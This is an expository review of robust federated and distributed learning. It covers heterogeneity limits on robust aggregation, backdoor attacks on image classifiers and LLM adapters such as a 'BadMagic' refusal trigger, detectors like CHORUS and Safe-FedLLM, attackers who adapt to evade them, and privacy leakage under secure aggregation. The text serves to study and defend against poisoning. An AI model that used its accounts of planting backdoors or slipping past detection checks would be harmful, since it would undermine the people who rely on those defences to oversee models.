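More data does not make three hospitals with different patients agree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what happens then. Their measure of heterogeneity uses gradients. A participant's gradient describes how its loss, or prediction error, would change if each weight changed slightly. Write g_i for the gradient of honest participant i, g for the average over the h honest participants, and ‖·‖ for length. The participants satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible setting of the model's weights,

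(1/h) Σ ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖g‖²

The left side is the average squared disagreement among honest participants. G covers the disagreement that remains once training has settled and the average gradient is zero. B allows for extra disagreement in proportion to the size of the average gradient. If G is zero and B is 2, the honest gradients typically differ from their average by up to twice the average's length.

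Older theory used G alone, which fails even on simple problems. For example, if two honest participants fit a single weight θ and have gradients θ and 0, their average gradient is θ/2 and their average squared disagreement is θ²/4. This disagreement grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, so no fixed G is large enough. It also equals the square of the average gradient, so G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly.

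The theorem concerns smooth, bowl-shaped losses, and μ measures how sharply the bowl curves. Let ε be the gap between the average honest loss of the finished model and the lowest value it could have. An algorithm can guarantee a finite ε against f Byzantine participants only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and even then

ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The breakdown point is the share at which every guarantee disappears. Theorists previously put it at one half, which is still right when B = 0, but it falls to 33% at B = 1 and 17% at B = 2. The table gives the consequences for 100 participants, and its last two columns show the middle factor of the error bound.

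| B | Most Byzantine participants tolerable | Factor with f = 10 | Factor with f = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 33 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

The error rises slowly at first and then very steeply near the breakdown point. Small groups can tolerate only a few Byzantine participants. A round of 17 updates, about the average for Covenant-72B, could tolerate eight at B = 0, five at B = 1 and two at B = 2. A run that assigns public text to participants at random probably stays close to B = 0, because their data hardly differ. Hospitals and banks can't redistribute their records in this way.

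The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the coordinator. Suppose 100 participants are fitting one weight and ten of them may be lying. Ten participants report losses that are lowest at 1, and another ten report equally steep losses that are lowest at 0. The remaining eighty report losses that are also lowest at 0 but one-eighth as steep. If the ten with steep losses around 0 are lying, the best model for the honest ninety is 0.5, because the ten steep losses around 1 balance the eighty flatter ones around 0. If the ten with losses around 1 are lying, the best model is 0. Because the coordinator receives the same messages in both cases, it must give the same answer, which is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

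The unavoidable error increases as the eighty losses become flatter and the first group's preferred value moves further away. G and B limit how far this can go. At the breakdown point, the limit on flatness disappears and the error can be arbitrarily large. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) used a similar pair of problems to derive a limit for training on random batches of data.

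A single developer would not face this ambiguity, because it could inspect the disputed data to see whether they were genuine. The proof also does not account for a coordinator that has its own trustworthy test data. The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that there are problems on which every algorithm fails, and it applies to bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks do not have. For other smooth losses, Allouah and colleagues derive a similar bound on how far training stops from a point where the gradient is zero.

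They also tested the prediction on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest participants held images of only one digit, while one to nine Byzantine participants reversed the sign of their updates. An extra step first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, but the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) all still failed once the Byzantine share passed a quarter.

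### How far the usual rules fall short of the limit

The breakdown point describes the best possible rule. To compare actual rules, theorists use a coefficient κ, the worst-case squared error of a rule divided by the average squared spread of the honest updates. When f of n participants are Byzantine, no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for ten Byzantine participants out of 100.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derived tighter bounds for Krum and gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after Multi-Krum was introduced. With the same 100 participants, their formulas put κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages 90 updates. Krum's κ is high because Krum returns a single participant's update, which may be as far from the honest average as any other.

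These coefficients matter because the known guarantee for training with a robust rule requires κB² < 1, and leaves an error proportional to

κG² / (1 − κB²)

At B = 1, the ideal κ of 0.125 gives 0.14 G², which matches the table above. Multi-Krum's κ is at least 0.5, so its guaranteed error is at least G², seven times as much. Krum's κ is above 1, so the guarantee does not cover it, although 10% is far below the 33% that theory allows an ideal rule. This doesn't prove that Krum would fail, but it leaves a verifier with no mathematical guarantee to rely on.

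Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that this error formula cannot be improved for rules about which only κ is known. They also showed that if each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, the error from chance variation between small batches of data fades away, but the error from heterogeneity remains. In their digit-recognition tests with 17 participants holding very different data, robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging even when nobody attacked.

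Making honest participants more alike can soften the limit. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reweights each participant's examples so that every category counts equally for every participant. Honest gradients then converge as the participants collect more data. The method suits a classifier whose participants have the same kinds of images in different proportions. It is less clear how it would apply to free text, which has no fixed list of categories. Byzantine participants can also distort the weighting by putting all their weight on the category that honest participants weight least.

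### Why a guarantee on average loss permits a backdoor

All of this theory bounds the average loss on honest participants' data, which a backdoor barely affects. Suppose a guarantee keeps the average loss within 0.01 of the best possible value. A backdoor that adds a loss of 10 on one input in a million raises the average by 0.00001, a thousandth of the permitted error. If the trigger never occurs in the honest data, the average does not change, so even a perfect guarantee, with ε equal to zero, would allow the backdoor.

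*Attack of the Tails* (2020) exploited this with "edge-case backdoors", whose triggers are natural inputs that the model would normally handle correctly but rarely appear in anyone's data. The attackers taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a digit reader to read sevens in old Swedish church records as ones, and a sentiment classifier to mark positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Two further tasks used people in traditional costumes and sentences about Athens. The backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were hostile.

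The researchers tested clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and added noise against one attacker who took part in every tenth round. In the aeroplane task, each round had ten participants, so the attacker supplied one update in a hundred. In some tests the attacker could change only their data. In others they also controlled their own training and repeatedly pulled their model back to within a set distance of the shared model, so that clipping had nothing to remove. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* had left open what an attacker who stayed within the limit could do.

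With careful tuning, attackers who controlled their training got past all five defences. Krum even helped them, because whenever it chose the hostile update, that update replaced the whole round's average. The paper acknowledges that attackers who could change only their data did less well. Clipping and the geometric median did not stop them, but Krum did in both tasks for which the paper reports this comparison, and Multi-Krum did in one. The attacks also weakened when honest participants held some of the rare images with correct labels, though they remained fairly strong when honest participants had half of them.

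### Later tests of the same rules

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Attackers controlled 10% of participants, and the coordinator selected participants at random. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the last 30 of 300 rounds of attack. The pixel pattern is a small fixed square added to an image.

| Rule | Photographs, pixel pattern | Photographs, edge case | Handwriting, pixel pattern | Handwriting, edge case |
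|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 46.6 | 65.2 | 91.6 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 66.9 | 93.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 26.4 | 88.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 85.6 | 93.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 0.2 | 96.5 |

The trimmed mean did worse than no defence in all four columns. Dao and colleagues say the median and trimmed mean failed because the attackers poisoned only part of each batch of data, so their updates differed little from those of honest participants. The researchers call Krum reliable against attackers who take part repeatedly. Their figures support this for the pixel pattern but not for edge cases in handwriting, where Krum was the worst of the five.

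The ranking reversed when the attackers all appeared in a single round with greatly enlarged updates. Clipping and the trimmed mean held the success rate on photographs below 1%, but the attack succeeded 76% of the time against Krum, because the enlarged updates lay close to one another and so looked like a consensus. No rule in the table helped against IBA, an attack that adjusts its trigger to the current model. It succeeded more than 97% of the time against all of them, although part of that success exploits weaknesses the model already had. One rule outside the table, which reverses changes that too few participants agree on, did better on edge cases and cut the handwriting attack's success rate to zero.

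These models had fewer than 20 million weights. When Zhao and colleagues tried Krum on language models with 7 billion weights, it worked until about half of the participants had poisoned data, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 1 to 2 percentage points. FoundationFL, a newer defence that adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median, did little better than no defence. In the theory, honest participants with contaminated updates count as Byzantine. Krum's failure at about half fits the formula for B = 0, since all ten participants drew their questions from the same distribution. This is the easiest case for a robust rule, and it differs from the chat-model experiments of Ye and colleagues, where all six robust rules failed.

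Krum can also work where its proof does not apply. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) used four participants, too few for the condition 2f + 2 < n to hold with even one attacker. Its backdoor attack succeeded 95% of the time under plain averaging, 50% under the median or trimmed mean, and 6% under Krum. When two of the four participants tried to reduce the model's general accuracy, the median and trimmed mean gave exactly the same error as plain averaging. For a consortium this small, the test results are more encouraging than the theory, but they come from one task and one set of attacks.

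### Honest participants with unusual data

Robust rules measure how unusual an update is, but honest participants with unusual data also send unusual updates. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states more generally that nothing distinguishes a Byzantine participant from an honest one with outlying losses. In the three-hospital example, the updates for one weight were +0.20, +0.10 and −0.50. The median is +0.10, so hospital C's patients have almost no effect on that weight. If C has a different population, the shared model may serve that population badly.

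*Attack of the Tails* measured this effect. The researchers gave Southwest Airlines images to the attacker and to ten honest participants. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest participants appeared in the same round and so supported one another.

In another test, one honest participant out of 90 had 588 extra photographs of planes from WOW, another airline, all correctly labelled as aeroplanes. Krum excluded the attacker, and the backdoor failed, but it also excluded the honest participant, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW's planes. Without a defence, the model learned both to recognise those planes and to follow the backdoor. Adding noise instead of filtering did not avoid this trade-off, because it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary images.

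A coordinator could loosen the filter to keep unusual participants, but an attacker could then send updates that deviate just as far. For a language model, a strict filter might exclude participants with text in a minority language or records of a rare disease, whose data are often the reason for training across institutions. A verifier who saw in a log that the filter had rejected 5% of updates could not tell whether they came from attackers or from the only hospital that treats a particular condition.

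## Testing the behaviour of each contribution

Robust aggregation rules compare updates as lists of numbers, but whoever receives an update can also apply it to the model, give the resulting model some prompts and read the answers. An honest hospital's update may look odd as a list of numbers and still produce ordinary answers.

Testing each contribution works best when the attacker has changed the model's general behaviour. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, for example, a coordinator who tested each adapter with a few dozen harmful requests would probably have noticed the hostile ones. To catch backdoors with unknown triggers, some newer detectors look for side effects, which are differences between a backdoored adapter and a clean one that appear even on prompts without the trigger.

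In distributed training, participants' contributions arrive separately, so a receiver can test each one before merging it. This is an advantage over a single developer training on pooled data, where the influence of a poisoned source mixes with everything else from the first step.

### How honest participants pass a backdoor on

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, built CHORUS, a detector of this kind for networks without a coordinator. Their experiments had 16 participants, each with three neighbours. In each of 24 rounds, every participant trained an adapter on its own data, sent it to its neighbours, and averaged its adapter with theirs. The base models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly-15k, two public collections of instructions and answers, and each participant had a different mixture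 of tasks.

One hostile participant wanted a model that answers normally but refuses any request containing the made-up word "BadMagic". It inserted this trigger into 600 of its own instructions (15% of its data for Alpaca, 30% for Dolly) and replaced the answers with the same one-sentence refusal. It also ignored the adapters it received, since merging them would have diluted the backdoor. Such a backdoor is easy to overlook because well-aligned models also refuse some requests.

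Without a defence, the attacker's three neighbours refused 48% to 63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and dataset. These honest participants had not trained on any poisoned examples, but they had absorbed part of the backdoor through averaging and then passed it on in their own adapters.

In the runs with Llama and Alpaca, the refusal rate stayed near normal for about twelve rounds and then climbed steeply. It reached 78% for the worst-affected honest participant, compared with about 5% when nobody attacked. A participant that waited for its own model to misbehave before checking for a backdoor could already have been passing it on for several rounds. This spread through honest participants also makes the attacker harder to identify, because a backdoor in someone's adapter does not prove that they planted it.

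### How CHORUS screens an adapter

Each participant sets aside 160 of its own examples, which it never shares, and builds test prompts from them. It uses these prompts to run two tests on every adapter it receives. One counts refusals and the other searches for memorised phrases.

The probe measures how readily an adapter copies a refusal from an example in its prompt. The receiver picks a random dictionary word, say "placid", and keeps it for the whole run. It then writes 30 prompts, each containing two ordinary questions with answers, a third question that includes "placid" and gets a refusal, and a new question that also includes "placid". A clean adapter mostly answers the new question, while a backdoored one tends to follow the example and refuse. The receiver flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of the prompts.

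The chosen word does not have to resemble the attacker's trigger. In one test with the word "the", a backdoored adapter refused 60% of the prompts and a clean one refused 6.7%. The probe therefore seems to detect a general tendency to copy refusals.

The sender's neighbours then exchange their scores, and each rejects the adapter if more than half of the scores exceed 25%. Suppose three neighbours get 60%, 40% and 15%. Two scores are above the threshold, so all three neighbours reject the adapter, including the one whose own probe missed the backdoor. The researchers preferred a vote to an average because a single false report can drag an average down. If two honest neighbours report 40% and 30% and an accomplice of the attacker reports 0%, the average is 23% and the adapter would pass. With a vote, the neighbours still reject it by two to one.

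The probe weakens as training goes on. In the Llama and Alpaca runs, the attacker's average score fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. The researchers think the adapter had by then memorised the link between trigger and refusal so firmly that an example in the prompt changed little.

The phrase search makes use of that memorisation. Receivers give the adapter similar prompts, but with a helpful answer to the third question. Nothing in these prompts suggests refusing, so any refusal must come from the adapter's weights. Each receiver collects phrases that recur in the output and shares them with the sender's other neighbours. For each phrase y, it then measures how much an example raises the probability that the model would produce y:

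Δ(y) = log-probability of y with y as an example in the prompt − log-probability of y without it

Both terms are averages per token. An adapter that never learned y gives it a low probability, which the example raises considerably. An adapter that has memorised y already gives it a high probability, so the example makes little difference. The receiver calculates Δ for the sender's adapter and for its own, and rejects the sender if, for any phrase,

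Δ_sender(y) / Δ_own(y) < 0.1

For the attacker's refusal sentence, Δ was about 1.07 for the receivers' own adapters, so the example made each token almost three times as likely. For the attacker's adapter, Δ was −0.08, giving a ratio of −0.07. Every model already assigns high probability to phrases like "Here is a", so the receiver first drops any phrase for which its own adapter's Δ is close to zero.

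In runs with one to three attackers, the ratio was at most 0.024 for attackers and at least 0.110 for honest participants. The threshold of 0.1 is just below the lowest honest value, which leaves little room for honest adapters that vary more.

A receiver stops merging a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row, and excludes the neighbour after three more within five rounds. It tests excluded neighbours again every ten rounds so that honest ones can return.

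### Results and the comparison with AlignIns

The table shows what percentage of requests containing the trigger the attacker's neighbours refused, averaged over the last three rounds. The last two columns show the percentage of honest adapters that receivers rejected. "Perfect exclusion" is a comparison in which participants knew who the attacker was.

| Model and data | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS | Perfect exclusion | Honest rejected, AlignIns | Honest rejected, CHORUS |
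|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 48.2 | 23.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 37.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 53.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 62.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3, Dolly | 60.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 4.7 |

With CHORUS, receivers caught every adapter the attacker sent. The 2.2% in the third row is 12 refusals in 540 answers, compared with 9 under perfect exclusion, so most of these refusals are normal for a clean model. Neither test was enough alone. In the Llama and Alpaca runs, the probe and vote together caught 90% of the attacker's adapters, and the phrase search caught 92%. The phrase search missed some in the first rounds, before receivers had collected enough output, but the probe was strongest in those rounds.

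*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents AlignIns, a refined way to compare updates as lists of numbers, designed for a coordinator that receives every update. The coordinator measures how closely each update's direction matches that of the current model, and how often the signs of the update's largest entries agree with the majority of participants. It discards any update more than one standard deviation from the median on either measure. In tests on image classifiers with 20 participants, four of them hostile, AlignIns lowered the average backdoor success rate on a standard set of photographs from 62% to 2%. It did about as well when participants held different kinds of images.

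Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, which each participant applied to its three neighbours' adapters. In three of the four settings, AlignIns stopped the backdoor about as well as CHORUS did, but it also discarded more than a third of the honest adapters. In the Llama and Alpaca setting, an honest participant's model refused every request containing the trigger at the end of one of the three runs.

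The rule rejects many adapters because the value furthest from the median is always at least one standard deviation away. Suppose three honest adapters score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53 on one of the measures. The median is 0.51 and the standard deviation is about 0.012, so the rule discards the adapter at 0.53, although all three are nearly the same. A larger group does not prevent this. When Biswas and colleagues calculated the sign measure over all 16 participants, AlignIns still rejected 48% of honest adapters in the first round. They used the default threshold. A looser one would reject fewer honest adapters but might also let more attackers through.

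Losing honest updates matters most when participants' data differ. Xu and colleagues found that AlignIns lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 59.2% on a harder image task with varied data and no attack.

Testing behaviour alone does not protect participants with unusual data. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with ARGUS, a forerunner of CHORUS for image classifiers from an overlapping team. Each receiver searches for a small patch of pixels that pushes images into the wrong category. An honest participant with mostly cat pictures sends an update that pushes many images towards "cat", which a receiver can easily mistake for a backdoor. When receivers acted on their own searches alone, they rejected 43.5% of updates if participants had similar data and 82% if the data differed greatly.

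However, different receivers recover similar patches from a real backdoor and unrelated ones from a false alarm. When receivers compared patches before deciding whether to reject an update, the 82% fell to 14%, about what it would be if they rejected only the attackers' updates. In that setting, the backdoor succeeded 6.9% of the time, compared with 78% without a defence.

### What the CHORUS experiments leave open

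All the backdoors in the CHORUS experiments produced refusals. The probe counts refusals, so it would miss a trigger that makes a coding assistant insert a security flaw. The phrase search might find other fixed outputs, such as a particular malicious link, but it seems unlikely to find outputs that are worded differently each time. ARGUS has a similar gap, because it looks for patches of pixels and does not cover triggers that are natural features of the input, such as the airline planes in *Attack of the Tails*.

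CHORUS also assumes an honest majority in every neighbourhood, a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. With three neighbours, at most one may be hostile. In a test with three attackers among the 16 participants, the researchers placed them so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour, and receivers again caught every hostile adapter. If the attackers had been placed at random, on average about one of the 13 honest participants would have had at least two hostile neighbours. Those two could outvote the third and get an honest adapter rejected.

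A receiver must also be able to trust its own adapter, because the phrase search uses it as the reference. If all participants had trained on the same poisoned public data, as in the experiments of Zhao, Hu and Liu, every adapter would have learned the attacker's phrase, and receivers would discard the phrase as generic before testing anyone's adapter.

CHORUS made the runs take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, mostly because of the phrase search. CHORUS added only about 400 bytes to each 80-megabyte adapter. The participants trained for only 10 to 25 steps between exchanges, so the relative slowdown would be smaller in a run with longer local training.

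### Labelled updates and screened data

Safe-FedLLM, which Tao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, classifies adapter updates without running the adapters. It uses only part of the adapter in the model's first layer and scales that part to a fixed length, so the classification depends only on its direction.

When 20% to 50% of participants were hostile, the best version, which inspects a separate second adapter, caught at least 99% of hostile updates to a Llama model and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. A version without the second adapter caught all the hostile updates but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 17% of honest ones. That version stopped revising its trust scores after 20 of the 100 rounds because updates drift during training. A participant whose behaviour changed in round 21 would therefore keep its old score.

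Labelled examples partly replace the honest majority that CHORUS and robust aggregation depend on. The classifier assesses each update separately, and the coordinator skips a round if the average trust score is too low. When half the participants were hostile, the best version gave safe replies 75.4% of the time on one pair of datasets, compared with 75.8% without attackers. Recovery was weaker when WildChat was the honest data, with safe replies 37% to 42% of the time, compared with about 53% without attackers.

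A classifier can also learn the wrong cue. Biswas and colleagues trained another detector, which classifies adapters by the geometry of their weights, on correct labels. It detected an attacker who ignored its neighbours' adapters, but it missed all 22 adapters from an attacker who merged neighbours' adapters as honest participants do, even though that attacker's backdoor worked every time. The detector had learned to recognise adapters that had not been influenced by anyone else's. CHORUS detected the merging attacker in every round of the one run that tested it.

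ProtegoFed, by Zhao and colleagues, screens training examples jointly across participants before the first round. In the main tests it found 92% to 100% of poisoned examples, but its precision was lower in some cases. In the test where it found 92%, about a quarter of the discarded examples were clean. The screening took about 13 seconds, and it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when the data contained no poison.

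The researchers also tested what happens when some participants report a false summary of their data. When 40% of them did so and trained on their poisoned data anyway, the honest participants still found 99.5% of the poisoned examples in their own data. But the finished model still had a backdoor that worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed, which filters updates, reduced that rate to zero. ProtegoFed fails when most of the data at every participant is poisoned.

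The table compares what each detector needs.

| Detector | Examples or reference | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | The current shared model; no labelled updates | None beyond sending updates |
| CHORUS | Private examples for prompts and the receiver's own clean adapter; no labelled updates | Scores and phrases from the sender's other neighbours, most of them honest |
| ARGUS | A few of the receiver's own labelled images | Recovered patches from a minimum number of honest neighbours |
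| Safe-FedLLM | Updates labelled benign or malicious, for the same base model | The same starting adapter; in the best version, an honestly trained second adapter |
| ProtegoFed | No labelled poison and no clean reference set | Participants screen their own data and report a summary |

All of them except ProtegoFed also need to read each participant's update separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

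### Attackers who know the detector

A detector that catches simple attacks may fail against an attacker who anticipates it. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a participant who anticipated performance and harmful-output checks reached 80% attack success with 7% detection, although the same checks had worked well against simpler attacks. CHORUS and Safe-FedLLM rely on other signals, so this result does not refute them, but it is a reason to ask how well each performs against an informed attacker.

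Biswas and colleagues assume throughout that attackers know the CHORUS algorithm, but in most of their experiments the attacker did not use this knowledge. In the one run where it did, the attacker knew the receivers' probe words and trained its adapter to do better on the probe. The receivers still excluded it in round 5, because the extra training had not yet taken effect.

When they tested it again in round 15, its scores were 6.7%, 16.7% and 0%, all below the 25% threshold. The probe and vote alone would have readmitted it, but the phrase search kept it out. The attacker had not trained against the phrase search, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could get past both tests at once.

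Zhao and colleagues tested ProtegoFed on poisoned examples designed to resemble clean ones. Detection fell to 62%, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. They argue that any effective backdoor must leave the pattern that ProtegoFed detects. Their test supports this for one way of hiding the poison, but another way might not weaken the backdoor as much.

The other detectors vary in how far they were tested against attackers who adapt to them. In the ARGUS experiments, Biswas and colleagues let attackers send misleading reports to protect one another and discredit honest neighbours, so the results include that kind of adaptation. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which defence the coordinator uses. They tried some attacks tailored to AlignIns but regard these as outside their main scope. Tao and colleagues report no test against an attacker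 who knew about their classifier or falsified the second adapter.

Tests are also harder to keep secret in a network without a coordinator. A coordinator can keep its test prompts and thresholds private, as a single developer can. Without one, every participant runs the detector, including attackers, who can try it on their own adapters before sending them. With CHORUS, only each receiver's prompts and probe word remain private.

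## Auditing without seeing the data or the individual updates

Most of the checks described so far require someone to read each participant's update separately. Many federated systems deliberately hide those updates, and federated learning by definition leaves the training data with its owners. An auditor therefore has much less evidence for judging the model than a developer training a model alone would have, although the auditor can recover some of that evidence, with trade-offs.

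### What an auditor does with training data

Suppose a coding assistant inserts a security flaw whenever a file mentions a particular client. An auditor who holds the training data can search it for the client's name, and might find forty files that pair the name with the flaw. If all forty came from one code repository, that repository is a likely source, and the auditor can retrain the model without it to see whether the model still inserts the flaw. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it gives the best evidence because it tests whether those files caused the behaviour.

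A single developer can't always do this either. The search is easy only once someone has noticed the behaviour and guessed what triggers it, and few developers would retrain a very large model on suspicion alone. Each step is harder when the data stay with participants.

Only the participants can search their own files, so an outsider has to trust the results they report, as with ProtegoFed's joint screening. A coordinator that has kept every update can test which ones train the model to insert the flaw and trace them to the participants who sent them, but it cannot see which files were responsible.

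Removing the cause is harder still. The coordinator cannot subtract the bad updates from the finished model, because in every later round the honest participants started their training from a model that already contained them. It would have to go back to the round before the suspect joined and ask everyone else to repeat their training, and some may have left or deleted their data by then. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes defences that need full access to the training data, or full control of training, as infeasible in federated learning.

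### How an update reveals data

Participants have good reason to hide their updates as well as their data, because updates can reveal the data. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds another number, the bias. After a single training example, the gradient for each weight is the neuron's error signal multiplied by the corresponding input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the error signal is 0.2, the gradients are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Anyone who sees these gradients can divide the first two by the third to recover the inputs exactly.

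With several examples, the gradients add up, so this simple division no longer works. Attackers have found ways around that, including for adapters. *MineGrad* (2026) reconstructed text almost perfectly from the adapter gradients of BERT and RoBERTa, two families of small language models.

The threat depends on how participants train. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) points out that an update is a scaled copy of the gradient only if the participant takes one plain training step. After several steps, or with the usual optimisers for language models, the update mixes many gradients. Participants in Covenant-72B took 30 steps between exchanges, which would have made this kind of reconstruction harder.

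### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Secure aggregation hides everything but the sum of the updates. Each pair of participants usually agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1 for one weight. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share −3. In each pair, the hospital that comes first alphabetically adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

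| Hospital | Update | Masks applied | Message to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + (−3) | −5 |
| C | −1 | − 4 − (−3) | −2 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The coordinator sees 13, −5 and −2. These sum to the true total of 6 because each mask is added once and subtracted once, but none of the messages resembles the update it encodes.

Now suppose C is hostile and its update is 60. With these masks it would send 59, which stands out only because the masks in the example are small. Real systems choose masks at random from a fixed range of whole numbers and wrap around at the end, like a clock. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses a range of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. With a range of 100, if C shares the masks 61 and 22 with A and B and subtracts both, an honest update of −1 becomes 16 and a hostile update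 of 60 becomes 77. Since the masks are random, either message could come from any update. The coordinator would see the total rise from 6 to 67 but could not tell which hospital had caused it, so it could only accept or discard the whole round. With a smaller attack, the total would not look odd either.

The protocol must also handle participants who drop out. If C's message never arrives, A's and B's messages add up to 8 instead of 7, the sum of their updates, because C's masks have not cancelled. In the EEG system, neighbouring participants hold pieces of C's secret key, which the coordinator can use to rebuild the missing masks. But if C was only slow, a coordinator that knew the masks could read C's update when it arrived. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the standard precaution, an extra private mask for each participant. Its three-participant example guarantees privacy against only one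 dishonest participant. If A and B both gave the coordinator their updates, it could subtract them from the total to get C's: 6 − 2 − 5 = −1.

Google uses secure aggregation in production. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes introducing it, alongside other privacy techniques, for the keyboard's language models. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that testing the combined model may not reveal the attack because the coordinator may lack suitable test data.

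### What the total still reveals

Secure aggregation hides a great deal of evidence from an auditor, and the privacy it provides is incomplete. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious coordinator could recover training data despite secure aggregation. In the attack, called NeuroImprint, the coordinator alters an adapter before sending it out for fine-tuning. As participants train, each example leaves its trace in a separate part of the adapter, so the traces stay distinct even after many steps and after the updates have been summed. The coordinator recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning examples, with their meaning largely intact, from four language models of up to 3 billion weights. The altered adapter did not reduce the model's performance.

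The attack works only if the coordinator has public text similar to the participants' private data and the participants accept an unusual adapter without examining it. Shi and colleagues call the altered adapter a privacy backdoor. In a reversal of the usual problem, the participants need to verify what the coordinator has sent them.

Even an ordinary participant can sometimes read the others' data. In the example, A knows the total of 6 and its own update of 2, so it can work out that the others contributed 4 between them. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) started with this kind of subtraction, then repeatedly looked for a sentence that fitted what was left and subtracted its effect. They recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word, and every sentence they reported was genuine.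 Their method assumes full fine-tuning with one plain gradient per participant in each round, so it does not apply directly to systems with long local training.

Developers can protect the total by adding random noise. Under differential privacy, removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance called δ. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with such guarantees in over 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The lowest ε limits the change to a factor of 2.7, but the highest allows a factor of almost 900,000, which is a very weak formal guarantee.

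A strong differential privacy guarantee makes it impossible to trace a behaviour to one person's data, because the model would have been almost the same without that data. For the same reason, it limits what an attacker with a single device can plant, though the limit is much weaker for an attacker with many devices.

### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A participant can prove some facts about an update without revealing it. The participant first publishes a commitment, which hides the update from everyone else and prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the coordinator that one statement about the hidden update is true and discloses nothing else.

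*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce norm clipping under secure aggregation. Each participant proves that its update is no longer than a set limit. This stops model replacement, in which an attacker submits an oversized update. In tests with image classifiers, a single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round without the limit, but failed when the limit was enforced.

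The limit did not stop an attacker who took part in every round and targeted rare inputs. This attacker gradually trained a digit-recognition model to misread European-style sevens. The backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds, and a similar one for photographs of aeroplanes took 500 rounds to reach that rate. Backdoors aimed at common inputs worked less than 10% of the time throughout. Lycklama and colleagues argue that in a system with millions of phones, no participant is likely to be selected so often. That is reassuring for a phone keyboard, but if three hospitals trained a model together, all three would take part in every round.

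The proofs also take a lot of computing time and bandwidth. For an update of about 262,000 numbers, a participant with a 16-core cloud machine needed about 155 seconds to create them and had to upload 51 to 75 megabytes, which is 48 to 72 times the size of the plain update. The coordinator needed another 19 to 20 seconds per participant to check them.

If the limit applies to each weight separately and not to the length of the whole update, the coordinator needs proofs for only a random sample of weights, which it requests after receiving the commitments. If an attack has to break the limit in at least 0.5% of the weights, a sample of about 3,700 would miss every violation only once in 100 million attempts. Sampling cut the participant's time to 9 seconds, although the upload stayed about the same size.

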